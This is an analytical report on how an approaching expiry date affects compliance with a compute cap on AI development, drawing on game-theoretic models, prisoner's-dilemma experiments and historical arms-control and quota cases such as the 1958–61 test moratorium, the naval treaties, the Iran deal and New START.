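When the 36-month pause expires, the leader may restart even if it has detected no violation, so a follower that violates the pause late has only the remaining months in which to overtake. A follower that starts in month 24 needs 5.74 months and has 12. In month 31.8, the time needed and the time left are both about 4.2 months. After that, a secret violation cannot put the follower ahead before the leader restarts, even if inspectors never find it. For example, a follower that starts in month 34 needs about four months and has two.

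Under the unraveling argument, the last period is instead the most dangerous, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Gan's example, the leader doesn't need to retaliate against a late violation, because it was about to resume anyway. The follower gains only from the months in which it advances and the leader does not, and few of those are left. If there is nothing to gain in the last period, the backward induction behind the unraveling argument cannot start.

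That conclusion covers only overtaking. A follower that cheated for the last three months would still start the race closer to the leader than it was before. Gan notes that the payoff of 3.2 no longer applies in that case but does not calculate a new one.

The most dangerous stretch of the main example is between months 18.9 and 31.8, when a follower has time to overtake and deterring it costs more than the countries will pay. This could also undermine cooperation earlier, because a country that expects the agreement to fail in month 19 can't count on a payoff of 2.5 for complying in month 12. Gan solves one review date at a time and leaves this out, but his formulas allow a rough estimate. If complying now carries a 10 per cent chance that the agreement later collapses into a race worth 1.0, the critical window rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months, and cooperation is supportable only until about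 month 8. If the chance is higher than about one in six, cooperation is not supportable even at the start. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since safety research during the pause would make a later race less dangerous, but it shows how unraveling could return, with month 18.9 acting as the last period.

A shorter pause would remove the dangerous stretch. If the pause ended by about month 26, any follower that began after month 18.9 would have less than the 6.9 months it needs. A longer pause would extend the stretch. In the variation where full-speed development takes 36 months, doubling the pause from 36 to 72 months leaves the last supportable date at month 19.1, but moves the date after which a violator can no longer overtake from month 31.7 to month 71.4. In this respect, a near and certain end date makes an agreement safer, contrary to what the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests.

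A shorter pause is riskier because it leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race from the start, 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If it doesn't, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent rather than 7.

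The restart would be very fast. By month 36, research capacity has grown eightfold, and the leader can do in 3.6 months the work that would have taken it 18 months at the beginning. This is a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates under a cap and then becomes available for training all at once. The overhang is large enough that the leader finishes first even if the follower cheated from the first day and went undetected for three years. If only finishing first mattered, a breakout by this follower would never be decisive. Gan's game therefore describes a world where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use it before either side finishes.

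### Equal rivals

How well a scheduled restart protects against cheating depends on the gap between the two countries' models. When the models are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. Even a run that began the day before the pause expired would produce a small lead. If every lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

Gan alternatively assumes that a lead is decisive only if it reaches a minimum size, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If equally matched rivals need a six-month lead, cooperation is never supportable at his baseline cost. If they need a 12-month lead, it is supportable until month 12.4. If a breakout is decisive only when it completes the whole 18-month development, cooperation is supportable until month 22.8.

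His formula can also be applied to the last weeks of the pause. By month 35, research capacity has grown more than sevenfold, so one month of secret work yields about as much progress as secret work during the first 6.4 months of the pause would have. A country that needs a 12-month lead can get it in about 2.3 months. The scheduled restart therefore protects against violations that begin after about month 33.7, or only after about month 35.1 if a six-month lead is enough. It protects the last 4.2 months against the follower in the main example.

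If Amodei is right that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, they are much closer to the equals in Gan's model than to the leader and follower. A fixed end date might then protect the United States against a late violation by a Chinese laboratory that is well behind, but do little to protect American companies from one another.

### How much weight the dates can bear

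The dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption. In one check, he replaces the catastrophe probabilities in the payoffs with those from his simulation. A race then becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart in response to a violation. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the agreement adds so little benefit that it lasts only until month 0.1.

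Gan pays less attention to the leader's temptation to break out than to the follower's, and fixes the window for answering a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is a decisive gain for the leader, then the leader becomes the harder country to deter and the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to 12.4. The model leaves out false alarms and any military secrets that inspectors might learn, each of which would make an agreement harder to reach. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make an agreement easier to reach.

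The shrinking of the window is a more robust result than any date, because it appears in every variation that has a window. It requires only that a follower can use its growing stock of chips for secret training while the leader's model stays the same. An agreement that limited the stock of chips as well as their use would make the window shrink more slowly. An agreement that let the leader keep improving its models below a compute limit might do the same, unless the follower learned from those improvements just as quickly.

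### Investing before a renegotiation

In Gan's model, countries can cheat, but they can't choose how many chips to buy. Climate economists have studied the opposite case, in which countries keep their promises but choose their investments. Harstad (2012), in *Climate Contracts*, models a treaty that limits emissions for a fixed number of periods and lets each country decide how much green technology to build. He finds that countries invest too little when the treaty is short or about to expire.

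The reason is what economists call a hold-up problem. A country with many wind turbines can cut its emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others will ask it to cut more. Countries that have built nothing can plead hardship and get a more generous limit. Each government foresees this and builds less as the negotiation approaches.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) uses a simple model to show how a country's cost of investing in technology changes over the life of an emissions treaty. Let k be the cost of a unit of technology, and let s be the share of its value that survives into the next period, after discounting. In the middle of the treaty, a country that builds one more unit now can build less later, so the real cost of having the unit today is (1 − s)k. In the last period before n countries renegotiate, the country keeps only 1/n of that later saving, because the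 others gain the rest through a lower emissions limit. The real cost is then (1 − s/n)k. With two countries and s = 0.8, it rises from 0.2k to 0.6k.

In this model, the distortion occurs only in the final period. Before then, each country invests exactly as much as it should, because the limits for the next period are already fixed and other countries can't demand a tighter one because it has built turbines. The result depends on Harstad's assumption that the treaty binds. It suggests that an expected end could change how countries invest in an agreement's final period without causing any of them to break it.

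Harstad describes two remedies. The treaty can set tougher limits for its final period, which forces countries to invest despite the coming negotiation, or the old limits can stay in force until the parties agree on new ones. In the second case, a country that has not invested is uncomfortable under the old limits and has a weaker bargaining position, so it has good reason to invest in advance. If the parties set those limits low enough, investment returns to the efficient level.

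Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show that the same distortion can persuade countries to join a treaty. In standard models at most three countries join, because staying out and benefiting from everyone else's cuts is more attractive. But suppose the others sign only a short treaty when an expected member stays out, hoping to include it next time. With a new negotiation always close, they invest little in green technology and emit more, which also hurts the country that stayed out. That threat can make joining worthwhile. In the version in Harstad's survey, a treaty can hold nine members when the discount factor is 0.9 and the net cost of technology is 1.2 times the cost of using less energy.

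The threat works only if the investment takes a long time. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second clean technology that countries can build quickly, and find that countries underinvest only in the slow one. If the quick technology is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and the large coalition disappears.

The evidence for these claims is mostly theoretical. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which countries that wanted concessions complained about Denmark's built-in advantage in renewable energy. He also acknowledges that there have been only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, which is too few to test a model.

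### From wind turbines to chips

Neither climate model includes AI, so applying them to a compute cap is an inference. The distortion might well be in the opposite direction under a compute cap. A wind turbine replaces the activity that a climate treaty limits, so a country that owns more turbines has less reason to emit. Chips make the activity that a compute cap limits more rewarding. They also strengthen their owner's bargaining position, because the owner would do better if the talks failed and a race began.

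Suppose two governments are negotiating the renewal of a cap. Renewal is worth 5.0 to them in total, and if talks fail, each gets 1.0 from racing. They divide the gain of 3.0 equally, perhaps through trade concessions, so each ends up with 2.5. Now one of them buys enough chips to raise its racing payoff to 1.4 and lower its rival's to 0.6. The gain is still 3.0, but an equal division now gives the buyer 2.9 and its rival 2.1. The buyer would therefore pay up to 0.4 for chips that it never expects to use for racing. If both governments do the same, the advantages cancel out and each ends up with 2.5 minus the cost of its chips.

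By this reasoning, an approaching renegotiation would encourage countries to stockpile chips even if all of them expected the cap to continue. But a government that had already adapted to a tight cap would be an obvious candidate for a tighter one, so countries might underinvest, as they do in Harstad's model, in things that make a low limit easier to live with. These could include inspection equipment or ways of getting more use out of existing models.

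Harstad's survey offers some indirect support. He distinguishes green technology from brown technology, such as oil-drilling equipment, which makes emitting more profitable and so raises the temptation to break a treaty. He concludes that a treaty that depends on voluntary compliance may need to limit countries' investment in brown technology as well as their emissions. Chips are more like drilling equipment than wind turbines, although the comparison is imperfect because chips also run the models that a cap allows.

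Other considerations could reduce the purchases. If governments expected a renewed cap to include strict limits on hardware, companies would hesitate to buy surplus chips that might become worthless. If the old cap stayed in force while the parties bargained, a failure to agree would not start a race, so a stockpile would add less to its owner's bargaining power. Eichner and Kollenbach's distinction between slow and quick investments probably also applies here. A government has little reason to buy equipment before the negotiation if it could get it within weeks of a failure, so the incentive to buy early should be strongest for equipment that takes a year or more to order and build.

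## Laboratory experiments: how people play when they know the last round

People have played the prisoner's dilemma in laboratories since 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher recruited two economists to play it and found some cooperation where the theory predicts none. In most later experiments where the last round is known, two subjects play a game of several rounds, see each other's choice after each round, and then start a new game with someone else. Each game corresponds to one compute cap, from signature to expiry. Because subjects play many games in a session, researchers can observe whether they learn to defect earlier in each game.

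### What players learn about the end

In *End behavior in sequences of finite prisoner's dilemma supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had subjects play 25 games of ten rounds each. Early play was erratic, but in the last five games, 96 per cent of games followed one pattern, in which both players cooperated until one defected and then both defected to the end. On average, subjects intended to defect first in round 9.2 in the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, so defection had moved earlier but had only reached about the last third of the game. Embrey and colleagues caution that the experiment used a single set of payoffs. Selten and Stoecker also had to infer some of the intentions from what subjects expected of their opponents, and the averages for different games cover different groups of subjects.

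Andreoni and Miller found the opposite trend in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). Fourteen of their subjects played 20 ten-round games, and the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

To find out why the two results differ, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's. At first, many subjects defect, go back to cooperating and then defect again. With practice they settle on a "threshold strategy", in which they cooperate as long as their partner does, up to a round they have chosen, and defect from then on. As subjects stop making stray early defections, the average first defection comes later. But the best reply to a partner who plans to defect in round 8 is to defect in round 7, which pushes the average earlier. The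 first effect can hide the second for a whole session, especially when games are long.

Their own experiment gave students at New York University more time to learn, up to 30 games each. In every version, each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the high-temptation version, a lone defector earned 87 and left the partner with 5. In the mild version, these payoffs were 63 and 22. Some groups played games of four rounds and others games of eight.

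| Version | Trust needed to cooperate | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| High temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Once subjects had some experience, almost none cooperated in the last round, whatever the payoffs, but first-round cooperation varied. In the eight-round game with only a mild temptation to defect, nearly nine in ten subjects still cooperated in the first round during the second half of the session. Cooperation was unraveling in that game too. Among pairs in which neither player defected in the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

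### Why longer games and milder temptation help

The "trust needed" in the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a partner will either defect throughout or cooperate until betrayed. A player who starts by cooperating loses R − S if the partner is a defector, because the player falls for it once and then defects too. If the partner is a cooperator, the player gains nC − T − (n − 1)R over n rounds compared with constant defection. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least

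(R − S) / [(R − S) + nC − T − (n − 1)R].

In the four-round game with high temptation, a player who always defects against a partner who cooperates until the other defects earns 87 + 3 × 39 = 204 points, the same as four rounds of mutual cooperation. Even a player who is certain the partner will play this way therefore gains nothing by cooperating. Over eight rounds, the same player would earn 408 points by cooperating and 360 by defecting, while the possible loss from cooperating would still be 34 points.

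Extra rounds seem to sustain cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, rather than because people can't think backward through so many steps, as many researchers had assumed. To test this, Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that the eight-round game with high temptation required the same amount of trust as the four-round game with mild temptation. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, even though the first has twice as many steps.

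With the payoffs used for the three-period cap, the formula gives 0.4 / 2.7, or about 15 per cent. By this measure, a compute cap would be easier to start than any of the four laboratory games. This figure holds only if the other side can respond to a breakout in the next period. A decisive breakout would bring 9.6 over three periods, compared with 7.5 for full compliance, so no amount of trust would make compliance the better choice.

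A session lasts about an hour and a half, too short to show where unraveling ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject's choices and simulated 1,000 games. In the eight-round game with mild temptation, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 per cent for a very long time, while falling slowly. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10 per cent. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the eight-round mild version the high-temptation payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games, so the difference was not due to a more trusting group of students. In the last game of the eight-round mild version, the best plan was to defect in round 5 or 6, but a player who waited longer lost only a few points, which is close to Radner's idea that players may ignore small gains.

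One experiment ran long enough to show the outcome directly. Mao and colleagues (2017), whose work Embrey and colleagues summarise, recruited 94 people online to play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection in a game initially moved earlier, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount.

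In the laboratory too, players cooperate more when they can respond to each other quickly. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) had 30 subjects play eight-round games with four sets of payoffs. Under the payoffs that least tempted players to defect, first-round cooperation rose from 50 per cent in the first game to 87 per cent in the last. Cooperation was much higher when players could instead change their choice at any moment, because a partner could retaliate before the defector had gained much.

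### Fixed against random endings

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) provides the closest laboratory comparison between a fixed and an open-ended term. Dal Bó recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Half of the sessions had games of one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. With a continuation probability of 3/4, the expected length was four rounds, the same as in the four-round fixed game, so the two games differed only in whether players knew in advance which round would be the last.

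| Cooperation in games 4–10 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, fixed | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random ending, four rounds expected | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In the fixed games, cooperation had fallen to about the level of one-round games by the last round. It also fell somewhat in the random games, but in those that lasted up to twelve rounds it stayed between about 25 and 33 per cent from round 5 onwards. In games with two expected rounds, 31 per cent cooperated in the first round when the ending was random, compared with 13 per cent when it was fixed.

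Dal Bó also tested whether the exact threshold matters. The threshold, (T − C) / (T − R), is 35/65, or 0.54, in one of his payoff tables and 25/55, or 0.45, in the other. At a continuation probability of 1/2, theory allows steady mutual cooperation only with the second table. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first table and 19 per cent with the second. But at a continuation probability of 3/4, well above both thresholds, the figures were still only 21 and 26 per cent.

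The gap between the two kinds of ending also widened with practice, as players learned the danger of a known last round. In the first game, average cooperation was 40 per cent with a random ending and 32 per cent with a fixed one. By the tenth game, it was 46 per cent with a random ending and 21 per cent with a fixed one.

Other experiments give less support to random endings. Normann and Wallace (2012) compared known, random and unknown numbers of rounds and found no significant differences in cooperation. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) found that cooperation lasted until closer to the end when players were unsure of the number of rounds than when everyone knew it. Many players kept cooperating even after the experimenters privately told them how many rounds remained, which fits Neyman's result on common knowledge. People may also try to anticipate the end even when they don't know when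 it will come. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, where people play repeated games against robots, some subjects cooperate and then suddenly defect, perhaps for this reason.

A die is also an imperfect stand-in for an open-ended treaty. Its odds are fixed and known to every player, whereas governments would disagree about a cap's chances of surviving and could end it themselves. An experiment by Schneider and Weber (2013) is closer to treaty-making in that players could choose how long their game would last. Cooperative players were more likely to commit to long games, and players cooperated more when they had chosen the length than when it was imposed. Rivals might therefore learn something about a government's intentions from its willingness to sign a long agreement.

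### Reputation, teams and conversation

Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' explanation of cooperation before a known end by varying how likely the opponent was to be committed to Tit-for-Tat. One group of subjects played 20 ten-round games against other people. In a second group, the opponent had a 50 per cent chance of being a computer programmed to play Tit-for-Tat, and in a third the chance was 0.1 per cent. A fourth group changed partners after every round. Cooperation was highest in the second group and lowest in the fourth, and it did not differ significantly between the first and third. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of subjects in each of the first three groups cooperated in round one, and fewer than 10 per cent did in round ten.

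These results support the reputation theory, but Andreoni and Miller also infer that some subjects arrive with a natural tendency to cooperate, which they call "homemade altruism". Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) compared one-round and ten-round games and concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain how people played.

The reputation theory did worse in *Revealed Reputations in Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2011). Subjects played games of ten rounds, moving one after the other in each round. Each player earned $7 if both cooperated and $4 if both defected, while a lone defector earned $12. After five games, the first mover could see how a new opponent had played earlier. Cooperation then rose, although the theory predicts that it should have fallen, because a selfish player with a visible record can no longer pass for a committed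 cooperator. Good records increased trust, but bad records did not reduce it. Cox and colleagues suggest that players decide how long to cooperate based on a naive guess about the opponent, without considering what the opponent expects of them.

Recorded conversations support this explanation. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) compared individuals with two-person teams, whose members discussed each choice before making it. Teams defected earlier than individuals and their cooperation unraveled faster, though it never disappeared. In discussion, they tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be planning the same thing. They also tended to stick with the round they had chosen in previous games, which slowed the unraveling. The teams were using backward induction one step at a time, prompted by experience,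 rather than solving the whole game before the first move.

When the ending is random, deciding in teams seems to have the opposite effect. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) found that teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and cooperated more steadily. Governments and companies also decide in groups. If the pattern holds for them, the choice between a fixed and an open-ended term would matter more for a compute cap than experiments with individuals suggest. It may not hold, because the laboratory teams had only two people, far fewer than a ministry.

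Opponents in most of these experiments could not talk to each other. Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let them talk freely, and between 95 and 100 per cent cooperated in the first round even though they knew when the game would end. They talked mostly about how much more they could earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment. After an early defection, the injured side typically wanted compensation before it would cooperate again. Governments negotiating a cap would talk at length, so the low first-round cooperation in games without communication probably overstates how hard it would be for them to start cooperating. The first-round result does not show that talking prevents defection in round ten.

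### What carries over to governments and companies

The parties to a compute cap would play the game once, so the first game in each session is a better guide than the thirtieth. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, average cooperation in that first game was 48 per cent in the eight-round version with mild temptation and between 28 and 36 per cent in the others. In the eight-round version with mild temptation, cooperation mostly broke down either at the very beginning or near the end, and the early failures became rarer only with practice. Inexperienced players also cooperated more at the end than experienced players did. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, between 14 and 37 per cent cooperated in the last round of their first game. A cap between parties with no practice might therefore be at greater risk in its first year, and at less risk just before expiry, than the results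 for experienced players imply. But governments have watched other agreements expire and have advisers who know the unraveling argument, so they would not be beginners in the way a student is.

The stakes in these experiments are harder to compare with those in AI. Subjects in Embrey and colleagues' experiment earned between $12 and $35, and Dal Bó's earned about $19 on average. A player who lost a round could retaliate at full strength in the next, and no outcome permanently harmed both sides. Larger stakes could make leaders more careful or more tempted to defect. Embrey and colleagues' results suggest that the ratio between the payoffs matters a great deal, and people disagree about what that ratio is for AI.

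Subjects also saw every defection at once, while a secret training run might go unnoticed for months. A few experiments with random endings gave subjects unreliable signals of each other's actions instead. Dal Bó reports that Aoyagi and Fréchette found less cooperation when the signals were noisier. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave some subjects signals whose correlation depended on the players' actions, which in theory should make cooperation easier to maintain. Many of these subjects took the correlation into account, but the group cooperated no more than subjects with independent signals, who were more forgiving. Forgiveness helps an agreement survive false alarms, but it also gives a cheater more time before others respond.

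These experiments differ most from a compute cap in that players could not prepare to defect. They had no way to cooperate in round 7 while building something that would make defection in round 8 more profitable. The teams that Kagel and McGee recorded did face a similar timing problem, since they wanted to defect just before their opponents. A company deciding when to order chips might reason the same way, but it would have less reason to hold back because a lawful order provokes no retaliation.

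## Past limits: what states and producers did as the end approached

Unlike laboratory subjects, governments and farmers who expected a real limit to end could prepare while still obeying it, for example by digging test shafts, planning bigger ships or breeding more cows. The table compares five such limits.

| Limit | When parties expected the end | What they prepared | Permitted or violation | When rivals found out |
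|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Increasingly from spring 1961 | Test sites and devices on both sides; a very large Soviet bomb | No rule forbade preparation | Four days before the first Soviet test |
| Naval limits, expired 1936 | Certain from December 1934, likely before that | Japanese and British battleship designs | Designs permitted; Italy secretly built oversized ships | US attaché reported Japanese designs in 1936 |
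| Iran nuclear deal, agreed 2015 | Staged dates known from 2015; collapse likely from 2018 | Research on better centrifuges | Permitted research, later open breaches | Almost at once, through inspectors |
| New START, 2011–26 | February 2021 | Missiles with room for more warheads | Permitted | Known throughout |
| EU milk quotas, 1984–2015 | 2003, confirmed in 2008 | Larger herds and new dairies | Permitted, but milk over quota could incur a fine | Visible in routine statistics |

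The test moratorium is probably the closest analogue to a compute cap. It halted the experiments that advance a technology, but Wellerstein notes in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) that both sides' stockpiles kept growing.

### Preparing to test while negotiating a ban

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests rested on public statements instead of a treaty, and nobody inspected it. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, and for further years if talks on a permanent ban went well. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but not the suspension. The Soviet Union nevertheless stopped testing on 3 November, and neither country tested again until 1 September 1961.

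American officials at first acted as if the moratorium would last. They dismantled most of their test equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. The armed forces put their Pacific proving ground into caretaker status once a long moratorium seemed likely, according to a 1961 manual cited in records posted online by ICAAD, an advocacy group. In April 1961, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked to install cables and instruments in Nevada so that it could test at short notice. General Betts, who headed military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, refused on 2 May because of "current sensitivity", according to notes in ICAAD's *DMA Central File* record.

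His position changed within three weeks. The Geneva talks had stalled, mainly because Moscow wanted a veto in the body that would run inspections. The Los Alamos laboratory told Betts that it had five devices ready and needed only suitable holes and electronics. Its director, Norris Bradbury, suggested doing the work under Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions. On 23 May, Betts ordered the mining crews in Nevada kept on and charged to Vela Uniform, which provided cover for the part of their work that would serve weapons tests. Ogle quotes Betts as warning that disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith.

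The Soviet preparations went further, but the evidence on when they began is indirect. From 1 September, the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days. Time's *The Atom* reported that autumn that most experts thought this required at least a year's preparation. An American intelligence estimate of 7 September, published as the U.S. State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), concluded that contingency work at the test sites had gone on for "many months" before Soviet leaders decided to resume testing, probably in late July.

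The decision seems to have come earlier. Wellerstein describes a meeting on 10 July at which Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. But according to Ogle, Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, at the end of July that he was under strong pressure to test but had so far put off the decision. If both accounts are right, Khrushchev misled McCloy about whether he had already decided.

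Soviet scientists developed the Tsar Bomba, the best-known test of the series and the largest bomb ever exploded, in only about four months. They had been thinking about giant bombs since 1960, and much of their head start came from a huge casing left over from a project the government had cancelled before the moratorium and from design principles they had tested in February 1958. An inspector looking for new activity would not have noticed the casing or the design principles.

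The US government learned of the plan only at the end. In early August, a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but that they had no evidence either way. On 28 August, the American negotiator in Geneva presented new treaty proposals, and the Soviet Union warned aircraft to avoid an area over Siberia. Two days later, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

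Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while negotiating. The United States had done the same on a smaller scale. Neither government had promised not to prepare, and both kept their preparations quiet. But the Soviet Union had said in 1959 that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. To justify resuming, it pointed to France, which had tested four times in the Sahara since February 1960, and claimed that the United States was about to test underground.

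According to the US State Department document, Soviet leaders had probably expected in the spring that Washington would resume testing first and take the blame. That expectation was reasonable. The US Joint Chiefs had been urging new tests since February, and a July poll found Americans in favour by more than two to one. In early August, Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister that he doubted it would be possible to wait much beyond the new year. Each side could therefore see its own preparations as a precaution in case the other resumed testing first.

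Kennedy asked his advisers whether the United States should test first even if the Soviet Union was not testing in secret and would respond to American underground tests by testing in the atmosphere. Livermore's John Foster said yes. Bradbury said no, because the Soviet Union could then overtake the United States if American tests stayed underground. Kennedy decided to order preparations but put off the tests. A government could therefore expect a limit to end and prepare for that without wanting to be the one to end it.

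In his later foreword to Ogle's book, Foster contrasts the Soviet ability to prepare elaborate tests in secret with America's self-restraint. He had wanted to resume testing in 1961, so he is not neutral, but the difference in results supports him. The American task force for Pacific tests had disbanded on 30 June, two months before the moratorium ended. Not every nuclear power pressed for an early return to testing. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that there was great reluctance in London and that neither the military nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it.

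### Battleships on paper

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 was to stay in force until 31 December 1936, and would end then only if a party gave notice two years before, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. Most rules in the London naval treaty of 1930 were set to expire on the same date, and the treaty required a conference in 1935 to draft a replacement, according to another text at the library. Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Time reported that the whole world had long expected it.

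In 1934 and 1935, Japanese designers were already considering 24 plans for a new battleship, with displacements from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, according to the reference site Navypedia. The Washington treaty allowed 35,000. By October 1935 they had settled the main features, including nine 460 mm guns, above the treaty's limit of 406 mm. According to NavWeaps, a site on naval weapons, they had by then also considered a longer version of the gun and rejected it because the extra power did not justify the weight.

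The treaty limited ships but not design work, so this preparation was permitted. Construction of the resulting battleship, *Yamato*, began on 4 November 1937, according to History Skills' *The Yamato battleship*. That was ten months after the limits expired and eight months after the design was ready. Japan therefore seems to have obeyed the tonnage limit on new battleships until it expired, although it had spent more than two years preparing for that date.

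An American naval attaché in Tokyo reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. According to an essay on NavWeaps, he also quoted secret testimony in which the navy minister looked forward to the "no-treaty period", when Japan could build ships so suited to its needs that it would not have to match its rivals in number. The United States had a warning before the limits ended, but it was inaccurate. Japan called the ships' guns a "special type 40 cm" to disguise their size, and American analysts still disagreed about them in 1944.

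Britain wanted the limits to continue, but it was the first of the two to start building again. It laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after a ban on new capital ships expired, which required months of design work and ordering beforehand. Britain planned to keep both ships within 35,000 tons, a limit it had renewed with France and the United States in a treaty of March 1936. It had therefore prepared to build as soon as the ban ended while still wanting restraint to last. A rival that tracked only its steel orders might not have realized that it still wanted restraint.

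In October 1934 Italy secretly violated the limits by laying down two battleships that it described as 35,000 tons but that came out at more than 40,000. It is hard to blame this violation on the approaching end of the limits, even though it came in their last years. Finke notes that several parties had already violated the Washington treaty, some only in spirit, before Japan gave notice. Japan had built overweight cruisers in the 1920s, when expiry was still a decade away. Cheating seems to have depended more on how hard it was to weigh a foreign warship than on how long the limits had left.

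### Iran and the one-year standard

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had several end dates. Limits on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last ten years. Limits on enrichment level and stockpile size were to last fifteen years, and some monitoring was to last longer. Everyone could therefore see from the start how Iran's legal capacity would grow.

American negotiators designed the limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, they estimated it at two or three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year for the deal's first ten years. The measure left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, but it gave governments a common estimate of how long they would have to respond.

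The standard would have expired before the stockpile limits did. Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15, because Iran would by then have more efficient centrifuges. Under an Iranian plan that the Associated Press obtained in 2016, Iran would have begun installing them in year 11, cutting breakout time to about six months. The response window would have shrunk, as in Gan's model, but on a schedule that all the parties had approved.

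The deal itself allowed some of the preparation. After eight years, Iran could start building up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors, the spinning parts that separate the uranium. The machines would have been nearly complete but unable to enrich anything. This is a clear example of how governments can allow progress towards readiness while keeping a delay between readiness and use.

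Nobody learned whether Iran would have tried to get further ahead as the scheduled dates approached, because the deal broke down first. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Until then, international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. Iran kept to them for about another year, then passed the stockpile limit in July 2019 after announcing that it would. Inspectors confirmed the breach the same day. Iran acted openly because it wanted the other parties to offer economic relief in return for compliance.

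Expiry also put pressure on the states enforcing the deal. Britain, France and Germany could restore United Nations sanctions through a special procedure, but only until October 2025, when the Security Council resolution behind it was due to lapse. They started the procedure in late August. Iran's nuclear work gave them plenty of reasons to act, but the approaching deadline explains much of the timing.

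### New START and the empty places on missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, could be extended only once, by up to five years. The two countries used that extension in February 2021, so both knew the treaty's limits would end in February 2026 unless they negotiated something new. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads for each side under the treaty's counting rules.

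Neither country had to build anything to prepare for expiry. Both kept spare warheads in storage, which the treaty permitted, and many of their missiles had room for more. The United States had 400 land-based Minuteman III missiles carrying one warhead each, though some could carry three. Its submarine missiles could carry eight but usually carried four or five. In 2023, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimated that both countries could roughly double their deployed strategic warheads by loading their spares.

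Bombers could receive additional weapons within days or weeks and submarines within months, but refitting the land-based missiles would probably take a year or more. The spare capacity dated from the Cold War and earlier rounds of reductions, and each side knew roughly what the other's missiles could carry. The danger was that there might be little warning once a government decided to use that capacity.

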